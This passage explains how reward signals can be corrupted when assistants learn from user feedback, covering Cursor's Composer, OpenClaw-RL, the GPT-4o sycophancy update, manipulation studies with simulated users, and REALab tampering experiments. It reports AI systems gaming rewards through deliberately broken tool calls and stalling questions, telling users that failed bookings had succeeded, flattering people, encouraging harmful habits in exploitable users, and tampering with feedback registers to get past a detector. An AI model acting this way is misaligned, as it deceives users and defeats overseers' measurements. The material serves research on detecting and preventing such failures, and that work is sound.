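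Randomness in a judge's scores is a smaller problem than a change of judge. The textbook formula p(s′, r | s, a) allows for scores that vary with fixed probabilities, but a new judge changes those probabilities.

OpenEnv's records may not show a change of judge. An environment has a version field in its manifest and an optional one in its metadata, but neither is tied to the judge. LLMJudge can save its settings with a model checkpoint, including the prompt, the pattern for extracting a number and the default score, but not the name of the judge model. Two training runs with different judge models can therefore have identical saved settings.

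Prime Intellect keeps stricter records of Verifiers environments. Its command-line tool lists each version with a content hash (a short code computed from the package's contents), and users can install an exact version such as 0.1.2. These measures protect users from silent edits to the package, but not from changes to a judge that the package calls over a network, because the judge's weights aren't in the package.

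Suppose an agent's average score rises from 0.62 in March to 0.70 in June, and the provider updated the judge in April. The agent may have improved, or the new judge may give higher scores for the same behaviour. If the developers kept the March episodes, they can check by running the June judge on them, since a rubric can score recorded actions and observations without a new call to step(). An average of 0.70 on the old episodes would mean that the whole gain came from the judge. PEBBLE's relabelling works in much the same way, but PEBBLE's own program updates the reward model, so it can detect each change.

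A frozen judge avoids the problem. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues train a language model against such a judge, which also reads reference material that the trained model never sees. In OpenEnv, a developer could get the same stability by running an open-weight judge locally, recording exactly which weights it uses, and giving the environment a new version whenever the weights or the prompt change. The drawbacks are that the developer has to run the judge and can't switch to a better one without making the old scores incomparable with the new.

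## Assistants trained on their users' reactions

Some developers now train assistants on their users' reactions, such as whether a programmer keeps a suggested edit or complains about it. Unlike a language-model judge, which a developer can freeze, users can change. The user is both the source of the reward and part of the environment, because the assistant's actions affect her and what she writes next.

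### One reply, two fields

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to rename a function. The assistant changes the name in one file and reports that it has finished. She replies, "No, that broke the build." The assistant needs this reply as its next observation, because it now has to repair the build. But the reply is also a judgement on the edit. Since step() returns the observation and the reward in separate fields, the designer has to get a number out of the sentence:

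```python
def step(self, action):
    reply = self.user.respond(action)   # "No, that broke the build."
    reward = judge(action, reply)       # -1
    return reply, reward, self.user.has_left(), False, {}
```

The reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the user's opinion because that opinion is part of the new state s′. Her reply is an observation of that state. The picture of a critic in the outside world, which Singh, Lewis and Barto called misleading for animals, is accurate for an assistant trained on its users' reactions.

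The reward of −1 makes the edit less likely in future but contains no information about the build. Because the split puts that information in the observation, a standard algorithm uses it to choose the next action and not to correct the last one.

A written reply is usually easier to match to an action than TAMER's key presses were, but it can take much longer to arrive. The programmer may answer in ten seconds or the next morning, and the code above would wait until she does. If she closes the window without answering, the designer has to decide how to interpret the missing reply.

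### Cursor Tab: accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Cursor started by training on whether programmers accept these suggestions, which is a simpler reaction than a written reply. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor turns these decisions into rewards.

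Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In Jain's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The zero point sets this threshold. If an accepted suggestion earned 1 and a rejected suggestion or no suggestion earned 0, a suggestion could never lower the reward, and the model would do best to always make one. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of a suggestion.

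RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. TAMER ignored a lack of feedback, but RLinf's rule records a rejection even if the programmer has only stepped away from the keyboard.

In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so two hours would bring in about 33 million. Cursor's algorithm is on-policy, so Cursor wants reactions to the current version. It updates the model only once per round of feedback, so a reaction can be two hours old when it reaches training and still apply to the newest model.

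The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. So the gain came mostly from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

### Composer: reactions to an agent's work

Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described the system in March 2026. They count the person who directs Composer as part of its production environment, along with the computer that executes its commands. The person is harder to simulate than the computer, which is their main reason for training on real use.

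Cursor's software turns users' responses into reward signals, based partly on the edits Composer makes. Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula. Users typically react within an hour of an edit. In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, updates the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. As with Tab, all or almost all the data comes from the version that Cursor is training. The reward is noisy, so each update needs a large batch, which a company with fewer users might struggle to collect in five hours.

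Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error. The changes in user behaviour are small, though they may add up if Cursor can repeat them several times a week.

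Composer also found two loopholes. One arose because Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, for instance with a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Leaving a reward out isn't neutral if the agent can influence which examples are discarded, even though it seems more cautious than inventing a number.

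The other loophole was asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Composer learned to do this because it could be penalized for bad code but not for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will notice. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but less reassuring when users like the behaviour that the developers would want to prevent.

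### OpenClaw-RL: learning from the reply

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. It uses the text of the user's reply to learn what they wanted instead of the assistant's response. Neither Tab's reward nor the measures in Composer's A/B test capture this.

The control flow is the reverse of Gym's. The user's software calls the model over a network whenever the user wants something, and each new request contains the user's reaction to the previous answer. The server pairs that answer with the reaction and sends both to a judge, while the model keeps answering other requests. No program has to wait for the user, but the last answer in a session may never get a score, because no message follows it.

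The judge scores the answer +1, −1 or 0. It can vote several times, in which case the majority decides. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also summarises it as a hint. Under the published instructions, the judge would probably treat some replies to the renamed function as follows.

| User's reply | Score | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, now add a test." | +1 | None |
| "No, that broke the build." | −1 | Perhaps none |
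| "You should have checked the other files first." | −1 | Find every use of a function before renaming it |
| "What time is it in Tokyo?" | 0 | None |

Under its instructions, the judge must treat any request for a change as negative feedback. That is right for the broken build. But if the programmer asks for one name, gets it, then changes her mind and asks for another, the assistant receives −1 for doing what she asked.

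To learn from a hint, the training code adds it to the original prompt and computes how likely each token of the old answer, and its main alternatives, would have been. Suppose the model gave the token "search" a probability of 0.1 at one position, and would have given it 0.4 with the hint. The difference in log-probability is ln(0.4) − ln(0.1), or about 1.39, which the program caps at 1. Training then makes "search" more likely at that position even without the hint. By default the program does this for the four most likely tokens at each position, so one reply produces many numbers, while step() returns a single reward.

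The score trains the model in a version of GRPO without the group. A live user sees only one answer to each message, so there are no other scores to average, and the score itself serves as the advantage.

A training step starts after every 16 samples, so the delay depends on how much people use the assistant. A single user might take hours to produce a batch. The program empties its buffer after each update to keep old data from accumulating, but an answer written while a training step is running may come from the previous version of the model.

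Wang and colleagues tested this with users simulated by the language model Qwen3-32B. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The AI assistant, a model with 4 billion parameters, counted as successful once its first answer met the user's wishes in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions this took over five runs.

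| Method | One model for all three users | One model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stores notes, no training) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

When each user had a separate model, training was no faster than letting the assistant keep notes. It did better only when the three users shared a model. The tests for success were also crude. Any grading comment of at least 100 tokens counted as detailed, and stock phrases such as "well done!" counted as friendly. After training, the assistant's comment on one piece of homework grew from four words to several paragraphs of praise with emoji. The experiment shows that a model can learn simple preferences from replies, but it doesn't show that real users would be happier with the model. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious feedback could poison a model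 that learns from it directly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind of training was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which involved many more real users. OpenAI rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

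According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the update's combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

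Even a useful signal such as user ratings can change which answer training favours. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the average user rating is 0.4 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the training code adds w times the rating to the primary signal, the totals are 0.8 + 0.4w and 0.6 + 0.9w. The honest answer has the higher total as long as w is below 0.4. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the primary signal still scores the honest answer higher.

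The ratings probably contributed to the failure, but it's unclear from OpenAI's account how much. OpenAI didn't publish the real weights, the age of the ratings or a comparison with a model trained without user ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. If a model learns to win approval, a test that measures approval will score this fault as an improvement, much as a loophole in an OpenEnv rubric also appears in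 the evaluation.

### Simulated users and targeted manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied this danger experimentally a few months earlier. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on feedback from simulated users in four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users want encouragement for harmful habits such as gambling.
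- In booking conversations, users ask for a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool always fails, and they can't see the error.
- In advice conversations, users are unsure whether to try something harmful.
- In political conversations, users hint at their own opinions.

Another language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The program treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. It trained the assistant on these examples with KTO, which needs separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, then collected new conversations with the updated assistant.

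Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The assistant told users that failed bookings had succeeded. When a pharmacist planned to sell her pharmacy's medication for gambling money, it called the plan clever. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

In these runs every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, only some of whom (the "gameable" ones) rewarded harmful encouragement. Each prompt included a short profile that hinted at the user's character, for example that she was easily swayed. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other users appropriate advice.

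The selection of examples may have increased the influence of the gameable users, who made up 2% of users. Only one conversation in sixteen, or 6.25%, became a positive example. If the gameable users gave the highest ratings, they could supply up to 0.02 / 0.0625, or 32%, of the positive examples.

Since the profiles nearly identified which users to target, Williams and colleagues ran follow-up experiments in which half of the users were gameable. In one, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the assistant learned to target people who liked red. In another, gameable and other users began with identical messages, so the assistant had to use their later replies to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others. Here a user's reply has a third use, which is to help the assistant guess what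 kind of person will give the next reward.

Suppose a harmful answer gets a reward of 9 from a gameable user and 2 from anyone else, while a good answer gets 5 from both. If q is the probability that the user is gameable, the harmful answer has the higher expected reward when 9q + 2(1 − q) > 5, or when q is above about 43%. An assistant that can't identify gameable users would therefore behave well when they are rare, but one that can identify them would get more reward by giving them harmful answers, however rare they are.

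The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model helped more. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model.

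Williams and colleagues used simulated users, partly for ethical reasons, and designed them to reward bad behaviour, so their results don't measure how often this happens in real products. The results show that a small group of users can teach a model behaviour that barely changes its average scores. Williams and colleagues also cite evidence from real people, a study by Wen and others from the same year in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who evaluated them.

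### A wrong measure or a changed person

Two faults can lead a model to earn high ratings for bad answers. The reward may have measured the wrong thing from the start, such as whether the user was pleased instead of whether the answer helped her. Or the model may have changed the person who gives the reward.

Suppose a user gives 9 out of 10 to an answer that praises a bad business plan. If she would have given it a 9 before she used the assistant, her rating was already a poor measure. If she would have given it a 4 then, but a month of flattery has taught her to expect praise, the assistant has changed its own source of reward. The formula R(s, a, s′) can describe both cases, since her tastes can be part of the state, but the remedies differ. A better measure, such as an expert's opinion of the plan, could fix the first problem. Asking the user more careful questions wouldn't fix the second,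 because the assistant would have changed those answers too.

Both of Composer's loopholes were gaps in what Cursor's scoring rules measured, and Composer could exploit them without changing any user's mind. The acceptance and retention figures for Tab and Composer are harder to interpret. If a programmer comes to trust the assistant and checks its work less carefully, she will accept more suggestions and leave more edits in place, even if the code is no better. Nothing in Cursor's posts suggests that this happened, but the figures alone can't rule it out. Having independent reviewers check the accepted code would help show whether it had improved.

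OpenAI's account of GPT-4o also mainly describes measuring the wrong thing. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. This could mean that the model changed its users, but OpenAI published no evidence that it did, and the update was fully deployed for only about three days before the rollback began.

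Williams and colleagues place their results in the same category. They chose "feedback gaming" over "tampering" because their assistants exploited flaws in how users gave feedback and didn't lastingly change the users' preferences. In the therapy setting, the assistant gave only one answer per conversation, so it couldn't change a user first and benefit later. In the booking setting, it gave users a false belief, and they based their ratings on that belief. This resembles OpenAI's 2017 robot, which only seemed to grasp the object.

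In the advice setting, the assistant comes closest to changing the user. It persuades her to try something harmful, she enjoys it, and her later ratings rise, so the assistant has changed the reward by changing her experience. But Williams and colleagues had specified that the harmful choice would feel good, and the conversations lasted only two turns. When they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly, so they couldn't test slower forms of influence.

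OpenClaw-RL's experiments can't show influence on users' tastes either, because each simulated user followed a fixed set of preferences. A direct test would need real people. Researchers could randomly assign them an assistant that learns from its users or one that doesn't, and have both groups rate the same answers before and after several months of use. If only the first group's ratings moved towards the kind of answer its assistant had learned to give, that would be good evidence that the assistant had changed its users' tastes.

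## REALab: an environment without a reward channel

Researchers can also study such influence in a simulation if the agent can alter its own feedback there. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, presents a simulated 3D world that stores the agent's reward as the distance between two blocks. The agent can pick up the blocks and so change the stored reward.

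REALab has no reward channel, so all feedback has to reach the agent through objects in the world. Kumar and colleagues wanted to drop the last of the five assumptions behind step(), that the agent's actions cannot alter the feedback it receives. They call this the secure feedback assumption. They use "tampering" to mean that an agent interferes with the feedback that represents its task and then pursues the altered version. In "gaming", the feedback arrives unaltered but measures the wrong thing, as when Composer learned to ask questions instead of editing code. REALab is meant to test only for tampering, so Kumar and colleagues assume that the feedback is accurate when it leaves its source.

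### A reward stored in two blocks

REALab stores feedback in objects called registers. The most common type consists of a base block and an offset block. The program writes a number by placing the offset block that far from the base block's original position, and reads it by measuring the current distance between the two blocks. If nobody has touched them, the reading equals the number written, apart from small errors in the simulated physics.

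Suppose the program writes 1 at one time step and 0 at the next, and the agent can push a block just before the first reading.

| What the agent does | First reading (1 written) | Second reading (0 written) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the blocks alone | 1 | 0 |
| Pushes the offset block 10 units to the right | 11 | 0 |
| Pushes the base block 10 units to the left | 11 | 10 |

The second write puts the offset block back, so pushing that block works only once. But writing never moves the base block, so pushing it adds 10 to every later reading. Kumar and colleagues designed the register this way because people's feedback can go wrong temporarily, as when a user gives one misleading answer, or permanently, as when her preferences change for good.

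The model is crude because moving a block shifts all readings by the same amount, whereas flattery might raise a person's ratings only for flattering answers.

### Two designers

The agent learns from the reward that Gymnasium's step() returns, and researchers sum the same reward to measure how well the agent did. REALab separates these two uses. An environment designer writes the true reward function, which is used only to score the agent and which the agent never observes. An agent designer chooses the feedback the agent learns from, such as rewards, demonstrations or advice.

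Kumar and colleagues trace this division to Singh, Lewis and Barto, whose grid experiment separated fitness from the reward rule. In that experiment the chosen reward still reached the agent securely, but in REALab it may not.

The agent designer knows the true reward function and may use it to produce the feedback by installing a meter, which measures a fact about the simulation, such as the number of apples collected. A scripted teacher, which Kumar and colleagues call a feedback provider, reads the meter and writes a number to the agent's register. The meter's value also sits in a physical register, which the agent can't read but can knock over. The agent can therefore corrupt what the teacher reads as well as what the teacher writes.

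### The corrupt feedback MDP

The mathematical counterpart of REALab is the corrupt feedback Markov decision process (CFMDP). It contains an ordinary Markov decision process, whose reward function r(s, a) is the true reward. It adds a set of queries, a set of possible feedback values and a corruption function c. The agent designer supplies a feedback function δ. One time step then goes as follows:

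- In state s, the agent takes an action a and submits a query k, which is a question to the teacher.
- The feedback function produces the true feedback, d = δ(s, k).
- The world moves to the next state, s′.
- The agent receives c(s′, k, d), which may differ from d.

A query can be an action that the agent is only considering. The corruption function c depends on the next state s′, so an action can alter the feedback that arrives at the end of the same step. If the agent has pushed the base block 10 units to the left, c(s′, k, d) = d + 10.

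The CFMDP includes the corruption function, because the world determines how feedback can go wrong, but not the feedback function, because the agent designer decides what feedback to ask for. In REALab, the corruption function follows from the physics of the blocks, so nobody has to write it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where the query is always the action taken, the feedback is the true reward, and c returns d unchanged. Gymnasium's step() fits only this case because it has no argument for a query.

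### Learning to unlock a door

In REALab's Unlock Door task, a large room contains small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. In the companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on this task. They measured the true return and counted an episode as tampering if a reading ever differed by more than 10 from the number written.

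One agent learned from rewards. A meter tracked its score, and the teacher wrote each change in the score to the register. The agent learned to ignore the apples, walk straight to the registers and carry them around. The returns it read were roughly 300 times as large as in the ordinary version of the task.

Other agents learned from value advice, which Uesato and colleagues treat as a kind of approval, like the feedback that TAMER and Deep COACH use. Approval already accounts for an action's later effects, so the discount factor γ was 0, as in TAMER. The teacher was a network that had learned Q values in the ordinary version of the task, and its approval for an action was that action's Q value minus the average Q value over all actions. These agents mostly gathered apples. They had no reason to cross the room to a register, because the walk would earn little approval. But they did pick up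 registers they passed on their route, because doing so raised the next reading.

| Feedback | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, delivered securely | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward, read from a register | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward, read from a register, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, read from a register (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, read from a register (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
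| Demonstrations, delivered securely | 8% | 14.0 |

The agent in the first row never learned from a register, so its 6% presumably comes from accidents, such as bumping into a block. Kumar and colleagues admit they have no principled way to distinguish deliberate tampering from carelessness, and recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

The demonstration figures come from agents that received the demonstrated actions securely. When these agents had to read the actions from a register, their returns were much lower, about half for one imitation method and a quarter for another. Kumar and colleagues saw no sign that the imitation agent was tampering on purpose. The returns fell because the teacher encoded each action to copy as a number, and a random bump to the base block could shift every later number in the episode. If action 3 means "turn left" and action 5 means "jump", a shift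 of 2 teaches the agent to jump when it should turn left. The same shift would not harm approval in this way, because it raises the approval for all actions equally.

The detector was a neural network trained to recognise tampering. It reduced the reward when it flagged possible tampering, and it ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering passed 50%. It caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it was rewarded for getting past it, and eventually learned to move the blocks in a way the detector didn't recognise. That agent tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

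These percentages depend on where the researchers put the registers. When the registers were too far from the apples, the agents never explored enough to discover tampering, so Kumar and colleagues adjusted the distance. The experiments show what an agent learns to do when it can discover tampering, but not how often agents in other environments will discover it.

### Asking about a different action

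The approval agents tamper because they always learn about the action they have just taken. If an agent picks up a register, the higher reading counts as approval for that action. The agent could instead describe each action to a person and wait for her score before carrying it out. The person would then score tampering before it could affect anything, but the program would have to stop for every answer.

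Uesato and colleagues' method, decoupled approval, achieves something similar without the wait. At each step, the policy makes two independent draws. The agent carries out the first action and asks the teacher about the second. With resets left out, the loop looks roughly like this:

```python
while training:
    action = policy.sample(obs)
    query = policy.sample(obs)            # a separate draw
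    next_obs = env.step(action, query)
    approval = next_obs["register"]
    policy.learn(obs, query, approval)    # not the action taken
    obs = next_obs
```

This step() takes two arguments and returns no reward, so it doesn't match Gymnasium's interface. Packing the action taken and the query into one action, and returning the approval as its reward, would restore the usual form. But a standard algorithm would then credit the reward to both and again reinforce tampering. The training code has to apply the approval only to the query, and a step() whose reward scores the action taken can't specify that.

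Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. The correct approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the approval the agent reads. (Uesato and colleagues analyse an example with these numbers.) Under ordinary approval learning, the agent reads 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

With decoupled approval there are four cases. In this example, the policy currently chooses each option half the time and has a preference score for each, as in the simplest version of COACH. The last column shows how much each case changes the score for working, before multiplying by the learning rate.

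| Action taken | Query | True approval | Reading | Change in the score for working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 | 11 | +5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 10 | −5.0 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average change is +0.25, the same as if tampering were impossible. Under ordinary approval learning, only the first and last cases would occur, each half the time, and the average change would be −2.25. Tampering still adds noise under the decoupled method, because changes of +5.5 and −5.0 cancel only on average, so the agent needs more samples.

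### Why the corruption cancels

The proof assumes that the corruption adds an amount b(s′) that depends on the state of the world but not on the query:

c(s′, k, d) = d + b(s′)

A policy-gradient algorithm multiplies the feedback by ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes the query k more likely. The average update is therefore

E[(δ(s, k) + b(s′)) · ∇log π(k | s)]

The next state s′ depends on the action taken, and the agent drew that action independently of k. The average of the product involving b(s′) is therefore the product of the averages, and the update splits into

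E[δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′)] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

The last factor is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, as in the argument about the KL penalty. This leaves only the first term, the update the agent would have made with uncorrupted feedback.

In ordinary approval learning, the query is the action taken, so s′ depends on k and the average can't be split. As a result, actions that lead to a large b(s′) become more likely.

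The proof covers a single update with a given policy. Q-learning adds a difficulty because its estimates combine readings from many versions of the policy. When the agent often tampers, it also often queries tampering actions, and the readings are high during those same periods. Tampering therefore gets a high estimated value, even though each query was independent of the action taken at the time. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for queries that the policy rarely makes.

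They tested the correction on the two-action example, with 100 runs from random starting values. With the correction, 98% of runs favoured the right action more than 80% of the time. Without it, 15% did, and with ordinary approval learning none did.

On Unlock Door, decoupling reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering from 18% to 6% of episodes, matching the agent with secure rewards. The Q-learning agent's rate fell from 26% to 12%, and its return rose from 9.5 to 11.9. The policy-gradient agent's return hardly changed (13.7, compared with 13.4), and with only two training runs per agent that difference means little. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random CFMDPs. The decoupled agent earned more than 80% of its teacher's return in all of them, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35%.

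Decoupling isn't always needed to keep tampering rare. In another REALab task, Seek-Avoid, the teacher's approval came from a network trained to avoid tampering. The ordinary approval agents tampered in only 1% of episodes there, no more than the decoupled ones.

### When tampering helps only itself

The assumption that corruption adds the same amount for every query won't hold in many real settings, according to Uesato and colleagues. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about those actions. For example, an assistant that persuades its user that flattery is helpful raises her approval of flattery and perhaps lowers her approval of honest criticism.

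In the two-action example, suppose tampering now adds 10 only when the query is also about tampering, and the policy tampers with probability p. Queries about working always return 1. Queries about tampering return 10 when the agent is tampering and 0 otherwise, which averages 10p. If p is above 10%, tampering looks better than working, and each update makes it more likely. If p is below 10%, the updates still favour working. This agrees with Uesato and colleagues' suggestion that the method may still work despite such actions if the policy rarely chooses them. They suspect this is why it worked in REALab, where the blocks don't satisfy the assumption exactly.

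Some corruption destroys the feedback altogether. If the register shows 100 whatever the teacher writes, every query gets the same answer and no algorithm can learn from the feedback.

The method also needs a teacher who can judge actions that nobody carried out, which is harder than judging results she can watch. In the experiments, the teacher was a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, so the agents had an accurate answer to every query. They trained for about 100 million steps. At four seconds per answer, a person would need more than twelve years without a break to answer that many queries. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their agents need too much data and point to more data-efficient methods such as Deep TAMER. A reward model could answer most of the queries, but the agent might then exploit the model's errors, which decoupling doesn't prevent.

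### Can the feedback be isolated?

A natural reply is that engineers can keep the feedback out of the agent's reach instead of storing it in two blocks on the floor. A simulator can compute the reward in a part of the program that the agent's actions don't change, and a robot can work in a different room from the computer that scores it.

Kumar and colleagues largely accept this for present uses of reinforcement learning. They write that careful design may sometimes satisfy the secure feedback assumption, and they treat isolation as an ordinary computer security problem. Training only on data collected beforehand would also help, since the agent can't influence judgements already made. But they expect practical systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which gives the agent another chance to influence the next batch.

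The REALab paper's main argument is that isolating the feedback from the agent gets harder as the task and the feedback become more entangled. A robot that stacks boxes can work without interacting with its supervisor, but a personal assistant's job is to talk to the person who rates it. Preventing the assistant from influencing that person would also make it useless.

This problem can also arise when the feedback doesn't come from a person. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a trading firm and earns reward for net profit. The firm holds many assets that are hard to value, and the system finds small changes to the accounting program that overstate their value. The firm could check the valuations by selling everything, but doing so often would be expensive. It might believe it owned $1 million in assets and discover too late that they would sell for $10. In agent frameworks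 such as OpenEnv, the scorer often has to read files that the agent has just edited, so the scoring isn't independent of the agent there either.

The reply is therefore right about CartPole and many robots, but it doesn't cover the cases where people most need human feedback. Whether it holds also depends on how capable the agent is. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to become more likely as agents become more capable, because a capable agent finds more ways to tamper and can better recognise when tampering would benefit it.

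Reports from 2025 and 2026 support their concern that capable agents will try to get around their scorers. The research nonprofit METR titled a 2025 post "Recent frontier models are reward hacking" (cited in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, 2026). In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers examined a hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on tests and tried to trick the automated system that evaluated them.

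Kumar and colleagues offer REALab as a "unit test", a small check that a program should pass before anyone relies on it. If an agent design tampers with blocks, its developers should be very wary of using it where real tampering is possible. Passing proves much less, because REALab's agents can finish their tasks without detecting the registers, and they have far fewer ways to interfere than an assistant that talks to people.

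### Assistance games

Under decoupled approval, the agent still maximises the feedback it reads, but the learning is arranged so that tampering doesn't benefit the agent. In an assistance game, the agent and a person act in the same world, and both try to maximise a shared reward that only the person knows. Her actions are evidence about that reward, not the reward itself, so an assistant that stopped her from correcting it would lose information without gaining anything.

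Researchers introduced the idea in 2014 and 2016, the second time under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". At each step, the person takes action a^H, the assistant takes action a^R, and both receive

R(s, a^H, a^R; θ)

where θ stands for the goal, such as a plan of the house the person wants to build. The person knows θ. The assistant has to infer it from everything she has done so far.

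Suppose an assistant is helping to build a house and thinks it equally likely that the walls should be three or four blocks high. A correct change earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so removing a block from the fourth row has an expected reward of 0. Then the person breaks one block in that row, without giving a score. The probability of doing this at that moment might be 0.2 for someone who wanted low walls and 0.01 for someone who wanted high walls and made a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the probability of low walls is now 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01), or about 0.95. The expected reward for removing another block from the fourth row is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the assistant should clear the row.

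In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that responds to corrections in much this way. Their game resembles Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. It has about 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and the assistant has more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment.

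PPO failed at this task. Early in training, the assistant had not yet learned what to build, so most of the blocks it placed were wrong. It lost a point for each wrong block and learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, which helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous because an assistant might stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

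Their own algorithm separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts the person's next move and the type of block that belongs in each cell. A search program then uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before the assistant acts. During training, a program based on recordings of five people took the place of the person.

| Assistant | Goal completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
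|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested an AssistanceZero assistant with real people. Participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert himself. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

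The experiment does not compare assistance games with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF usually assumes a single agent and that labelers would have to compare single moves. More than half of an assistant's actions are movement, and nobody can say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The results therefore show that assistance games can work at this scale, but not that they beat learning from human preferences.

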